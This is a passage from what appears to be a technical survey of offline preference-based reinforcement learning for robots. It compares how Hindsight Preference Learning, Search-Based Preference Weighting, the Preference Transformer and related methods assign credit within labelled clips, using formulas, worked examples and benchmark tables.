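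Taranovic and colleagues, who avoid dividing a segment's score among its steps, report that a model trained on segments predicts much better for whole segments than for single steps. This indirectly supports the view that reward learning errs in assigning credit within a segment, though it doesn't show that attention corrects the error. Their labels also come from a program with access to the true rewards or to estimates of long-term value.

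## Hindsight Preference Learning: rewards that depend on what happened next

Another way to assign credit within a segment is to let the reward of each step depend on what followed it. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people judge the early steps of a segment by how they turned out. Buying a lottery ticket looks wise if the ticket wins, but this is no reason to reward buying tickets in general. Their method therefore uses preference labels to learn a reward for each step that depends on what happened next in the segment, then averages that reward over what might have happened next when it trains the policy.

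Hindsight Preference Learning has little in common with Hindsight PRIOR despite the similar name. It does not weight steps by importance or use attention to redistribute returns. It also comes from a different team from Gao, Shi and colleagues, who worked with expert demonstrations.

### One reward, two formulas

During reward training, the score of a clip with $H$ steps is

$$\hat G(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r(s_t,a_t\mid\sigma_{t:t+k})$$

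where $\sigma_{t:t+k}$ is the part of the clip from step $t$ to step $t+k$, or to the end of the clip if that comes first. The score goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. With $k=0$, the reward depends only on the current state and action, as in the Markovian baseline.

A robot choosing an action does not know what will happen next, so the policy needs a reward without the future in it:

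$$\hat r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat r(s,a\mid\sigma')\big]$$

Here $p(\cdot\mid s,a)$ describes how often each future follows that state and action in the unlabelled recordings. Suppose the reward learned from the labels is 2 for a grasp followed by a lift and −1 for a grasp followed by a drop. If 70% of grasps in the recordings are followed by lifts and the rest by drops, the policy receives $0.7\times2-0.3\times1=1.1$ for a grasp.

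### What the variational autoencoder does

A simulated robot rarely passes through exactly the same state twice, so a program cannot count which futures follow a given state and action. Gao and colleagues instead train a variational autoencoder, a three-part model that compresses data into short codes and can also generate new codes.

- The encoder $q$ turns a recorded future into a code $z$. It is a transformer whose mask hides earlier steps, the reverse of the mask in the Preference Transformer.
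- The decoder $p$ reconstructs the future from the code and the current state and action.
- The prior $f$ predicts which codes are likely from the current state and action alone.

All three train together on the unlabelled recordings, with the loss

$$L_{\text{VAE}}=-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(\sigma_{t:t+k}\mid s_t,a_t,z)\big]+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid s_t,a_t,\sigma_{t:t+k})\,\|\,f(z\mid s_t,a_t)\big)$$

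The first term is large if the decoder reconstructs the future badly. The second, which Gao and colleagues weight by $\beta=0.1$, is large if the encoder uses codes that are unlikely under the prior.

The reward model then takes a state, an action and a code. For a labelled clip, the code comes from the encoder, which has access to the real future. The policy's reward is the average over 20 codes drawn from the prior. As a check, the researchers compared one recorded clip with its reconstruction and found a close match. They also simulated many futures from one state and action, and the more probable futures tended to have more probable codes.

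The default $k$ is 5, which is about 0.15 seconds in the human-labelled locomotion clips. A stumble can therefore change the reward of the push-off just before it, but not that of a bad movement two seconds earlier. This short window is much narrower than the idea that people judge each action by the overall outcome.

### A gamble with four labels

The motivating example is a choice between two actions. The risky action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and to a bad state with a reward of −1 in the other 90%, so it earns −0.8 on average. The safe action always leads to a neutral state with a reward of 0. The reward model has four labelled pairs to learn from:

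1. A risky clip that ends well beats a safe clip.
2. Another pair of the same kind has the same label.
3. A risky clip that ends well beats a risky clip that ends badly.
4. A safe clip beats a risky clip that ends badly.

Every label is correct, but the sample is misleading. Three of the five risky clips end well, which is 60% instead of 10%.

Suppose all rewards start at zero and training takes one step of size 1. Each label then raises every reward in the preferred clip by 0.5 and lowers every reward in the other by 0.5. For the Markovian baseline, the first two labels raise the reward of the risky action, the third leaves it unchanged because both clips contain the action, and the fourth lowers it. Hindsight Preference Learning instead keeps a separate reward for each outcome of the risky action.

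| | Markovian baseline | Hindsight Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, good state follows | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Risky action, bad state follows | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Safe action | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Good state | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad state | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Neutral state | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Risky action, as rewarded in policy training** | 0.5 | −0.75 |

In the last row, Hindsight Preference Learning gives the risky action a reward of $0.1\times1.5-0.9\times1.0=-0.75$, below the safe action's −0.5. The Markovian baseline puts the risky action one point above the safe one. It also still gets the fourth label wrong, because it gives the risky clip that ends badly a return of −0.5 and the safe clip a return of −1. More training corrects this, but if the rewards can take any value, the risky action ends up with a slightly higher reward, about 0.1 compared with −0.1 for the safe action.

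Gao and colleagues ran both methods with 500 random seeds, using unlabelled recordings in which the agent picked its action at random. Although both methods predicted all four labels correctly in every run, the baseline gave the risky action the higher reward in almost half of its runs, while Hindsight Preference Learning consistently favoured the safe one. Perfect accuracy on the labels is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model has divided the credit.

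A failure rate near one half is roughly what chance would produce. The labels barely determine which action gets the higher reward, because every clip keeps the same return if the reward of the risky action rises by 1 and the rewards of the good and bad states both fall by 1. The network's random initialization therefore has a large influence on which action that is.

The error is less harmful than it looks because the same shift leaves the total reward of taking the risky action unchanged, so a policy that correctly adds up present and later rewards makes the same choice as before. Even the true reward gives both actions 0 at the first step, because the gains and losses come only in the states that follow. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may still lead to the best policy, but they argue that their reward is more robust because it favours the right action at the moment of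 choice. This should help when the algorithm's estimates of later rewards are poor.

### Averaging over luck and over mistakes

The gamble comes from *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), which studied a related problem with policies that learn to imitate whichever recorded actions led to a requested return. In the paper's version, one action gives a return of 100 with probability 0.01 and another always gives 10. A policy asked for a return of 100 picks the first action, although that action's average return is only 1.

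Yang and colleagues warn that a variational autoencoder does not solve this, because its code for the future can reflect luck as well as the agent's own later actions. A policy that follows a code from a lucky future cannot reproduce that luck. Hindsight Preference Learning avoids this failure by averaging over many codes instead of choosing a favourable one.

But the average also includes the robot's later mistakes. As Yang and colleagues put it, an optimal policy should maximise over what it controls and average only over what it doesn't. Suppose the robots in the unlabelled recordings dropped the cup after eight of ten grasps because they pulled back too fast. If a grasp has a reward of 1 when a lift follows and −1 when a drop follows, its average reward is −0.6, even though a more careful policy could lift the cup every time. Pushing the cup, with a reward of 0, would look better. The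 reward for the lift itself may still make grasping worthwhile, but it first has to offset a penalty caused by other robots' mistakes.

This matters less for policies that stay close to the recordings, as policies trained without new practice usually do. It also matters less when $k$ is small, since the robot has little time to make a mistake in five steps.

### Results with human and scripted labels

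Gao and colleagues tested the method on twelve sets of recordings. For the four Hopper and Walker2d sets, they used human labels collected by Kim and colleagues, 500 for each set from a partly trained robot and 100 for each set that includes expert behaviour. Four more sets come from Adroit, a simulated robot hand that turns a pen or hammers a nail. Gao and colleagues say the Adroit labels are also human and credit them to Kim and colleagues, whose main experiments do not include the hand.

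For each of four Meta-World tasks, Gao and colleagues used 500 pairs labelled by a scripted teacher, from data released with *Inverse Preference Learning*. The recordings mix noisy expert behaviour, attempts at other versions of the task or other tasks, and random movement.

Every method trained its policies with Implicit Q-Learning except one, which only imitated the preferred clips. The table shows scores averaged over the tasks in each group, with five runs per task. The Meta-World scores are success rates in percent.

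| | Labels | True reward | Imitating preferred clips | Markovian baseline | Preference Transformer | Hindsight Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Human | 99.7 | 9.2 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 90.0 |
| Adroit, pen | Human | 81.0 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 11.6 | 52.0 |
| Adroit, hammer | Human | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Meta-World | Scripted | – | 29.5 | 55.5 | 32.0 | 61.3 |

Hindsight Preference Learning had the highest score of the learned methods in ten of the twelve tasks. Its most striking result was on recordings of people turning the pen, where it scored 70.9 and the Markovian baseline scored 14.1. But the standard deviation over the five runs was 23, and the score fell to 44.7 when AWAC, another algorithm for learning from fixed recordings, trained the policy. On the other pen recordings, imitating the preferred clips scored 31.1, almost as high as Hindsight Preference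 Learning's 33.1. The hammer scores are barely informative, since even the true reward produced a score below 2.

Hindsight Preference Learning scored about six points higher than the Markovian baseline on Meta-World, but this does not show that it captured human hindsight. The scripted teacher added up rewards that depend only on the present state and action, so its labels do not depend on the future. The averaged reward may help because it accounts for the next few steps, so a useful action receives some reward before its result arrives.

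The lead also depends on how good the baseline is. With the same locomotion labels, the better-tuned Markovian model in *Inverse Preference Learning* came within 2.2 points of Hindsight Preference Learning. On Meta-World's plate-sliding task with 500 labels, the Markovian model succeeded in 54.6% of attempts, compared with 43% for Hindsight Preference Learning. The 54.6% is the best point on a learning curve, so it overstates the model's typical performance, but the model also had only the labelled clips to learn from.

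### The Preference Transformer's lead shrinks in a retest

Gao and colleagues reran the older methods with their own code, so their study is also a retest of the Preference Transformer. The largest change was on hopper-medium-replay, the recordings of the partly trained Hopper.

| | Markovian baseline | Preference Transformer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay, Kim and colleagues | 11.6 | 84.5 | 73.0 |
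| Hopper-medium-replay, Gao and colleagues | 64.3 | 77.4 | 13.1 |
| Locomotion average, Kim and colleagues | 62.4 | 83.7 | 21.3 |
| Locomotion average, Gao and colleagues | 77.7 | 80.6 | 2.9 |
| Locomotion average with AWAC, Gao and colleagues | 64.2 | 79.1 | 14.9 |

With the same labels and policy algorithm, the average lead fell from 21 points to 3. On hopper-medium-replay, the remaining 13-point lead is about one and a half times its standard error over five runs, so it could be due to chance. Most of the lead first reported in locomotion therefore seems to have come from a baseline that performed unusually badly on one task.

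The spread in the original results supports this. Kim and colleagues reported a mean of 11.6 for the baseline over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 30.3. One run scoring about 90 and seven scoring close to zero would produce almost exactly these figures. A baseline that usually collapses but occasionally does very well probably has a problem with training stability as well as with its account of human judgement.

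One possible cause is the overall level of the rewards, which preference labels on clips of equal length don't determine. An episode of Hopper or Walker2d ends when the robot falls, so if every step has a negative reward, falling early can give a higher total than continuing. Gao and colleagues prevented negative rewards in these tasks for all the reward models they trained, and report that performance in some of these tasks was much worse without this change. They link the problem to the survival instinct that Li and colleagues described.

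*Inverse Preference Learning* derives rewards from the policy's value estimates, without a reward network. Removing a penalty that keeps these implied rewards close to zero lowered the score on hopper-medium-replay from 73.6 to 10.4. According to the paper, without the penalty the rewards can keep growing, and the value estimates can grow with them.

The policy algorithm may also have played a part. With the true reward, Implicit Q-Learning scored 97.4 on hopper-medium-replay in the new study and 83.1 in the original, so Gao and colleagues had a stronger version of it. Even with this stronger version, the Preference Transformer scored lower than before. It was 19 points behind the true reward in the retest, whereas it had almost matched it in locomotion in the original experiments.

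The Preference Transformer may still have some advantage. Its lead was 15 points when AWAC trained the policies, and Gao and colleagues argue that AWAC exposes weaknesses in a reward that Implicit Q-Learning can hide. They also changed details of the Preference Transformer, giving it three attention layers and selecting the reward model without held-out labels. But in Meta-World it did much worse than the Markovian baseline with either algorithm (32% against 55.5% with Implicit Q-Learning, and 35% against 55% with AWAC). None of these retests covers AntMaze, where the Preference Transformer's original lead was largest.

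### Mismatched recordings, longer futures and fewer labels

Labelled clips often show different behaviour from the recordings that train the policy. Gao and colleagues tested six such mismatches with Hopper and Walker2d. In one, they learned the reward from clips that included expert behaviour, then trained the policy on recordings of a mediocre robot. Hindsight Preference Learning outperformed the other methods in most of the six tests and usually learned faster. The method should help most in these cases because it averages over futures from the recordings that train the policy. In the gambling example, this averaging replaces the misleading 60% with the 10% chance of success.

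Averaging 20 rewards could also help by cancelling out noise. To test this, the researchers trained 5 or 20 Markovian reward models from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The resulting policies were still worse than those from Hindsight Preference Learning, so the benefit depends on averaging over different futures.

The tests of $k$ support the same conclusion. In the Meta-World tasks, success rates generally rose as $k$ increased from zero, then fluctuated or fell once $k$ passed a certain length. Gao and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder represents long futures poorly. If so, the method is limited in the cases that most motivate it, clips whose early steps matter because of something that happens much later.

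They also varied the number of labels, which tests feedback efficiency more directly than the experiments with the Preference Transformer or Hindsight PRIOR. Hindsight Preference Learning beat the Markovian baseline at almost every label count, up to 1,000 per Meta-World task, with ten runs per setting. It also beat the baseline at almost every amount of unlabelled data, from 10% of the recordings to all of them. A robot with plenty of unlabelled recordings can thus reach a given success rate with fewer labels, at least when a scripted teacher provides them. Gao and colleagues did not vary the number of human labels or ask the human labellers whether later events had changed their view of earlier ones.

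## Search-Based Preference Weighting: importance taken from expert demonstrations

Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW) takes its weights from a recording of an expert doing the task, whereas the Preference Transformer takes them from the labels and Hindsight PRIOR from the robot's motion. Gao, Shi and colleagues designed SPW for robots that learn from fixed recordings. They argue that demonstrations and comparisons complement each other. Demonstrations give guidance at every step, but they are hard to record and show only a few ways of doing the task. Comparisons are easy to collect but don't show which steps mattered. In SPW, the demonstration determines how much each step of a labelled clip counts, and the labels determine whether its reward goes up or down.

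### From distances to weights

For each state-action pair in a labelled clip, the program searches the demonstration for the most similar pair and records the distance $d_t$ between them. A softmax turns the distances into weights, and the clip's score is the weighted sum of its rewards:

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-d_j/\tau)},\qquad \hat G(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

The score goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as before. The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the steps closest to the demonstration, while an infinite temperature makes all the weights equal, which gives the Markovian baseline.

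Suppose a clip consists of an approach, a grasp and a lift, and the temperature is 0.7.

| | Approach | Grasp | Lift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest expert step | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Importance weight | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Weight times reward | 0 | 0.45 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

If a person prefers this clip to one that scores 0, the label raises the reward of the grasp almost three times as strongly as the reward of the approach. Gao, Shi and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 2 and infinity with 200 labels. The robot did best at 0.7 and clearly worse at infinity, which makes the weights equal.

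The formula for the score is the same as in the Preference Transformer, but the weights are fixed before reward training starts. Training therefore can't offset a smaller reward with a larger weight, a possibility that made the Preference Transformer's rewards ambiguous. The reward model is an ordinary Markovian network.

### Why the Markovian baseline learns nearly flat rewards

Gao, Shi and colleagues plotted the reward at each step of two segments, one from box-close, in which the arm puts a lid on a box, and one from dial-turn. The Markovian baseline gave almost the same reward to every step, although the true reward changed considerably within each segment. SPW's rewards followed the true ones closely.

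As in the grasp-or-lift example, the training loss allows this because it depends only on each segment's return. If the true rewards in a preferred segment are 0, 0, 0 and 4, predicting 1, 1, 1 and 1 gives the same return and therefore the same loss. Each label also pushes the predicted reward at every step of a segment by the same amount, and neighbouring steps look alike to the network, so training easily reaches flat rewards. A losing segment that contains the same early steps without the success rules them out, but 100 labels may include few such segments.

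Taranovic and colleagues found that the problem grows quickly as segments get longer. They trained policies from the values a model gave to single steps, keeping the total amount of training data about the same. Success rates fell sharply once segments were longer than one step, and most of the drop had occurred by a length of about 16 steps.

The Bradley-Terry formula may also contribute. In a 25-step segment, a lead of only 0.12 per step is enough for a probability of 0.95. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exponentials with the returns themselves:

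$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\hat G(A)}{\hat G(A)+\hat G(B)}$$

With this version, a probability of 0.95 requires one return to be 19 times the other. Even without importance weights, this change produced a more useful reward from the same labels in two of three tasks. With 500 labels, it raised the Markovian baseline's success rate from 50.5% to 70.2% in lever-pull and from 50.2% to 77.3% in dial-turn, but it hardly helped in box-close (10.3% to 11.3%).

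### Divergences of 0.48 and 4.46

To compare the learned rewards over many steps, Gao, Shi and colleagues plotted how often each reward value occurred in peg-unplug-side, where the arm pulls a peg out of a socket. More than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05, and only a few were high. The Markovian baseline put most of its rewards between 0.4 and 0.5, treating most states as average. SPW matched the true distribution fairly well, though it assigned high rewards somewhat too often. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 0.48 for SPW and 4.46 for the baseline.

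These divergences compare only how often each reward value occurs, so shuffling SPW's rewards among the steps would leave its divergence at 0.48. The curves for the two segments show high rewards at the right moments, but two segments are a small sample. A correlation between the learned and true rewards over all steps would have tested credit assignment more directly.

### Meta-World with one demonstration

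The main experiments covered eight Meta-World tasks with a single demonstration, 100 or 200 labels, and five runs per setting. The strongest competitor was LiRE, the full method of Choi and colleagues. It sorts clips into ranked lists by comparing each new clip with some of those already in a list, so a few labels produce many pairs. The table shows success rates in percent.

| | Markovian baseline, 100 labels | SPW, 100 labels | Markovian baseline, 200 labels | Preference Transformer, 200 labels | LiRE, 200 labels | SPW, 200 labels |
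|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg-unplug-side | 32.8 | 45.2 | 28.4 | 32.4 | 39.6 | 63.2 |
| Box-close | 1.6 | 46.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 25.6 | 41.2 |
| Sweep | 40.4 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 74.8 |
| Sweep-into | 32.4 | 57.6 | 24.8 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Handle-pull-side | 30.0 | 53.2 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| Dial-turn | 34.0 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 43.2 | 50.4 | 48.4 |
| Drawer-open | 92.4 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
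| Lever-pull | 98.0 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 72.8 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| **Mean** | 45.2 | 62.1 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 56.1 | 68.7 |

With 200 labels, SPW had the highest success rate in six of the eight tasks, and LiRE led in the other two. On average, SPW did better with 100 labels than the Markovian baseline with 200, so the demonstration saved more than half of the labels in this comparison. The individual figures are noisy. The baseline's success rate in sweep fell from 40.4% to 23.2% when the number of labels doubled, and the standard deviation over the five runs with 100 labels was 28.5 points.

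Adding SPW to LiRE gave worse results than either method alone. Gao, Shi and colleagues suspect that LiRE's formula, which has no exponentials, lets the weights push the rewards of competing segments too far apart.

### The Preference Transformer on Meta-World

With 200 labels, the Preference Transformer did worse than the Markovian baseline in six of the eight tasks. With 100 labels, it scored 0.0 against the baseline's 40.4 in sweep, 72.4 against 92.4 in drawer-open and 75.6 against 98.0 in lever-pull, but it did better in sweep-into (45.6 against 32.4). A more flexible reward model has more ways to fit a small set of labels. Learning the weights along with the rewards does not seem to have produced a better reward here.

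Results on individual tasks differ between studies. With 500 labels, Choi and colleagues also found that the Preference Transformer scored lower than the baseline in sweep (43.1 to 79.8), but it scored much higher in lever-pull (82.4 to 50.5). Gao, Shi and colleagues found the opposite in lever-pull, where their Markovian baseline reached 98% with a fifth as many labels. The averages across tasks are more consistent, and neither group's averages show a clear advantage for the Preference Transformer. Over the eight tasks that Choi and colleagues tested, it was almost level with the baseline with 500 labels (40.9 to 40.4) and behind it with 1,000 (38.7 to 43.8).

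*OPRIDE* (2026) compared the Preference Transformer with OPRL, a method from Shin and colleagues that trains several reward models and asks for labels where they disagree. The Preference Transformer scored 80.7 to OPRL's 11.7 in a basketball task, but 31.9 to OPRL's 82.0 in picking objects from a bin. In ten tasks tested by Taranovic and colleagues, the Preference Transformer scored 73.5 with 500 labels, slightly more than the 70.7 of a baseline that values each step separately. Differences this large and inconsistent between tasks suggest that the data and implementation matter at least as much as the attention weights.

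### 200 human labels

Gao, Shi and colleagues also asked experienced annotators for 200 comparisons in each of two tasks. The clips came from policies of different skill levels.

| | Preference Transformer | D-REX | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 19.2 | 2.0 | 56.4 |
| Sweep-into | 39.2 | 40.4 | 70.0 |

D-REX uses the demonstration to create extra labels that rank the expert above ordinary behaviour. SPW's lead over both methods is large. Gao, Shi and colleagues suggest that human preferences depend on a few key states and that SPW identifies them. But SPW had a similar lead over the Preference Transformer in box-close when a program labelled the clips by their rewards (41.2 to 0.8), so human judgement is not needed to explain its success with human labels. The researchers did not test the plain Markovian baseline with the human labels or record which states the annotators considered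 important.

Taranovic and colleagues collected human labels more broadly, with 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people who did not write the paper. In door-open, the Preference Transformer succeeded in 76.9% of attempts and the step-by-step baseline in 64.0%. But imitating the recordings alone reached 73.6%, so most of the Preference Transformer's success did not depend on the labels. In button-press, the two reward-based methods were close, at 55.2% and 53.2%.

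### Does the benefit come from the weights or the extra data?

SPW receives an expert demonstration, but the Preference Transformer, LiRE and the Markovian baseline do not. Comparing SPW with these methods shows what a demonstration and the labels can achieve together, but not whether weighting is a good way to use the demonstration. Gao, Shi and colleagues therefore tested other methods given the same kind of expert data.

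Imitating the demonstration without any labels succeeded in 72% of attempts in drawer-open but only 7% in sweep-into. SEABO, which also uses no labels, rewards the robot for staying close to the demonstration. It succeeded in only 1.6% of attempts in drawer-open and 0% in lever-pull. In sweep, however, it reached 54.4%, compared with 50.0% for SPW with 100 labels, so similarity to the expert was almost a good enough reward on its own in that task.

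Three other methods combined the demonstration with the labels:

- The first trained the policy to imitate the expert before starting preference learning, and averaged 41.5% over the eight tasks with either 100 or 200 labels.
- The second trained the reward model on SEABO's rewards before using the labels, and averaged 30% with 100 labels and 31% with 200.
- D-REX averaged 47% with 100 labels and 45% with 200.

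SPW's averages were 62% and 69%. The first two methods did worse than the Markovian baseline, which used no demonstration, so expert data does not automatically help. These results are good evidence for weighting as a way to use a demonstration. They don't show whether recording a demonstration is a better use of a person's time than labelling more clips, which depends on how hard the robot is to operate.

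### The same weights in Hindsight PRIOR's loss

SPW and Hindsight PRIOR differ in where they get their weights and how they use them. To separate these differences, Gao, Shi and colleagues put SPW's weights into Hindsight PRIOR's redistribution loss, which pulls each step's reward towards that step's share of the segment's return.

| | Markovian baseline | Redistribution with SPW's weights | SPW |
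|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep, 100 labels | 40.4 | 39.2 | 50.0 |
| Sweep, 200 labels | 23.2 | 36.8 | 74.8 |
| Handle-pull-side, 100 labels | 30.0 | 31.2 | 50.4 |
| Handle-pull-side, 200 labels | 27.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| Dial-turn, 100 labels | 34.0 | 34.4 | 46.4 |
| Dial-turn, 200 labels | 44.0 | 38.4 | 48.4 |

The redistribution version, which uses the weights as reward targets, did little better than the baseline without weights, averaging 34.9 against 34.8 with 100 labels. The same weights helped considerably when used in a weighted sum.

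Gao, Shi and colleagues suspect the cause is a conflict between the squared-error loss and the preference loss. Redistribution forces the steps that most resemble the expert to have the highest rewards in any segment with a positive return. This is close to SEABO's reward, which failed in several tasks. In the weighted sum, similarity to the expert affects only how strongly a label changes a step's reward, so the label can still lower the reward of a step that resembles the expert.

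The result may also depend on how heavily the squared-error loss counts. This test sums the squared errors over a segment, whereas Verma and Metcalf averaged them, so the loss is larger for the same $\lambda$. The test also didn't use Hindsight PRIOR's attention weights, so it doesn't show that they are poor. A natural way to test them would be to put attention weights from a world model into SPW's weighted sum.

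### A decisive mistake gets little weight

SPW gives the most weight to steps that resemble the demonstration, so mistakes, which usually don't resemble it, get less. Suppose a person prefers the clip from the first example, in which the arm approaches, grasps and lifts the cup, to one in which it approaches and grasps the same way but then drops the cup. An expert never opens the gripper at that point, so the drop has a distance of 2.5 from the demonstration. The table shows each step's weight at a temperature of 0.7, and how much one training step of size 1 changes its reward if all rewards start at zero.

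| | Approach | Grasp | Lift | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the clip with the lift | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.39 | |
| Weight in the clip with the drop | 0.26 | 0.71 | | 0.03 |
| Change in reward with SPW | −0.05 | −0.13 | +0.19 | −0.01 |
| Change in reward with equal weights | 0 | 0 | +0.17 | −0.17 |

The person rejected the second clip because of the drop, but SPW lowers the grasp's reward about ten times as much as the drop's. The grasp appears in both clips, so with equal weights its two changes cancel. They don't cancel in SPW because the weights in each clip must add up to 1, so a step that resembles the expert gets a larger share when the rest of the clip goes badly. The robot still learns to prefer lifting to dropping, but the gap between their rewards is smaller than with equal weights.

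This weakness might not appear in the Meta-World results, because the written rewards there mostly measure progress towards the goal, and a successful expert passes through the states with the highest rewards. It would show much more clearly in the preferences of a person who rejects clips because the arm hits something or moves dangerously.

A step can also resemble the expert's without being important. If every clip begins with the same reach as the demonstration, those opening steps get large weights although they don't affect which clip people prefer. And if the expert lifted a cup by its handle, most of the weight in a clip where the robot safely lifts it by the rim may go to the approach rather than the lift.

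### Importance from a vision-language model

A large pretrained model can also be used to estimate each state's importance without a demonstration. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses a vision-language model to compare two videos of a robot and to rate how far the task has progressed in some of the frames. It then fills in ratings for the frames in between and converts the ratings into weights with a softmax. A Kullback-Leibler term pulls the rewards in each segment towards these weights, as in Verma and Metcalf's gridworld method.

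The researchers trained this reward model with and without the importance weights. It learns from images in which a program makes the robot arm transparent, so that only the objects are visible.

| | Without importance weights | With importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep-into, success rate | 75.3 | 94.0 |
| Drawer-open, success rate | 71.3 | 88.7 |
| Hammer, success rate | 12.7 | 49.3 |
| Peg insertion, success rate | 0.0 | 36.0 |
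| Mean of seven Meta-World tasks | 42.3 | 59.0 |
| Correlation of learned reward with task progress | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The correlations are averages over the seven Meta-World tasks and three tasks with cloth, rope and water. The weights correlated with progress at only 0.48, lower than the rewards learned without them. They still improved the result, presumably because their errors differ from those of the labels. The full method, which adds a reward that a language model writes as code, reached a mean success rate of 99.0% in Meta-World.

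These weights measure progress, so a low weight pulls a step's reward down. This would handle a dropped cup better than SPW does, because a low weight in SPW means that the label has little effect. But no person supplied any labels, and because the arm is invisible, the reward model can't distinguish gentle movements from dangerous ones. Ni and colleagues tested whether the reward tracks the task, which is a narrower question than whether it captures what a person wants.

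Progress can also be a poor guide to which moments decide success. *Facet-0* (2026), a robot control model for precise work involving contact, learns from rewards and not from preferences, but its designers encountered this problem when choosing which frames to emphasise. Ranking frames by return favours visible progress, whereas decisive contact takes up few frames and advances slowly. They instead score a frame by how much better the next $N$ steps went than a learned value estimate $V$ had predicted:

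$$\delta_t=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}r_{t+j}+V(h_{t+N})-V(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the information available to the value estimate at step $t$. Even this score would mostly select frames in which the robot moves freely, so the program ranks contact frames and free-movement frames separately. Suppose four free-movement frames score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two contact frames score 0.3 and 0.1. Taking the best three overall selects no contact frames, while taking the better half of each group selects the frames scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Ranking the groups separately relies on the assumption that contact matters, which suits inserting a peg but not every task.

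### Edited clips and stated reasons

*PRIMT* uses a language model in a way that can isolate a decisive mistake. After a clear preference, the language model identifies the steps that caused it and edits one of them to make the preferred clip worse, for example by delaying the gripper. The program keeps the edited clip only if the language model then judges it to be worse than the original. An additional loss separates the rewards at the edited step:

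$$L_{\text{edit}}=\log\big(1+e^{\hat r(s^{\text{edited}})-\hat r(s^{\text{original}})}\big)$$

The loss is 0.64 if the original step has a reward of 0.6 and the edited one 0.5, and 0.13 if the rewards are 2 and 0. A second term keeps the rewards of the unedited steps the same in both clips. In tests on opening a door and picking up an object, removing either the edited clips or the additional loss clearly reduced the final success rate.

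Because the two clips are almost identical, their shared steps cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula, so even an ordinary preference loss acts mainly on the edited step. However, the language model edits the recording without running the simulator, so if it makes the gripper miss the cup, later steps can still show the cup rising. The edited step is also only the language model's estimate of the cause, and the preference labels came from pretrained models too.

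People can supply this information themselves by looking at certain parts of a clip or by giving a reason. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use short reasons such as "because it avoids collisions". A language model turns the reason into a direction $\psi$ in the space where the reward model describes clips. The method splits a clip's description $\phi$ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

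$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

For example, if $\phi=(2,3)$ and $\psi=(1,0)$, the two parts are $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$. Training makes the first part account for the preference. The stricter version of the method also requires the second part to receive the same reward in both clips.

In the main test, a robot should handle the larger of two cubes, but in the training clips for each task the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours. In the picking task, a reward model trained without reasons chose the right clip in 54% of pairs, and one trained on two tasks together chose it in 60%. Adding reasons raised accuracy to 82%, and it was still 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. But programs generated all the reasons, which in this test always named the one feature that mattered.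 Explanations from people would be less consistent and sometimes wrong.

A reason identifies a feature of the behaviour, such as the size of the cube, but not when in the clip that feature mattered. The method could in principle show this too, because it builds the description of a clip by combining descriptions of its steps. If it adds them, each step has its own share of the reward along the direction of the reason. Hwang and colleagues evaluated the method by its predictions for whole clips and by the success of the resulting policies, so they did not test whether it assigns those shares to the right steps.

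## Whether importance weights can be read as reasons for a preference

Suppose a model gives a grasp a weight of 0.6 in a clip that a person preferred. There are three ways to read that number:

- The model relied heavily on the grasp when it computed the clip's score.
- The model would have predicted a different label if the grasp had gone differently.
- The person preferred the clip because of the grasp.

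Each of the three readings needs different evidence. The model's formula shows how it computed the score. To learn what would change the predicted label, a researcher has to change the clip and run the model again. Only the person can provide evidence of what they based their judgment on. The Preference Transformer's weight plots peak at a turn and at a flip, and these peaks are compatible with all three readings.

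The Preference Transformer's weights describe part of its computation, since $w_t\hat r_t$ is what step $t$ adds to the score. But the network computes each reward and weight from summaries of everything up to a given step, so the contribution credited to a grasp may depend on the approach before it. Hindsight PRIOR's weights describe how a different network, the world model, predicts motion.

### The same score from different weights and rewards

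Two models can agree on a clip's score and disagree about both the weights and the rewards.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the grasp | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the lift | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reward of the grasp | 1 | 0.2 |
| Reward of the lift | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight times reward, grasp | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weight times reward, lift | 0.4 | 0.5 |
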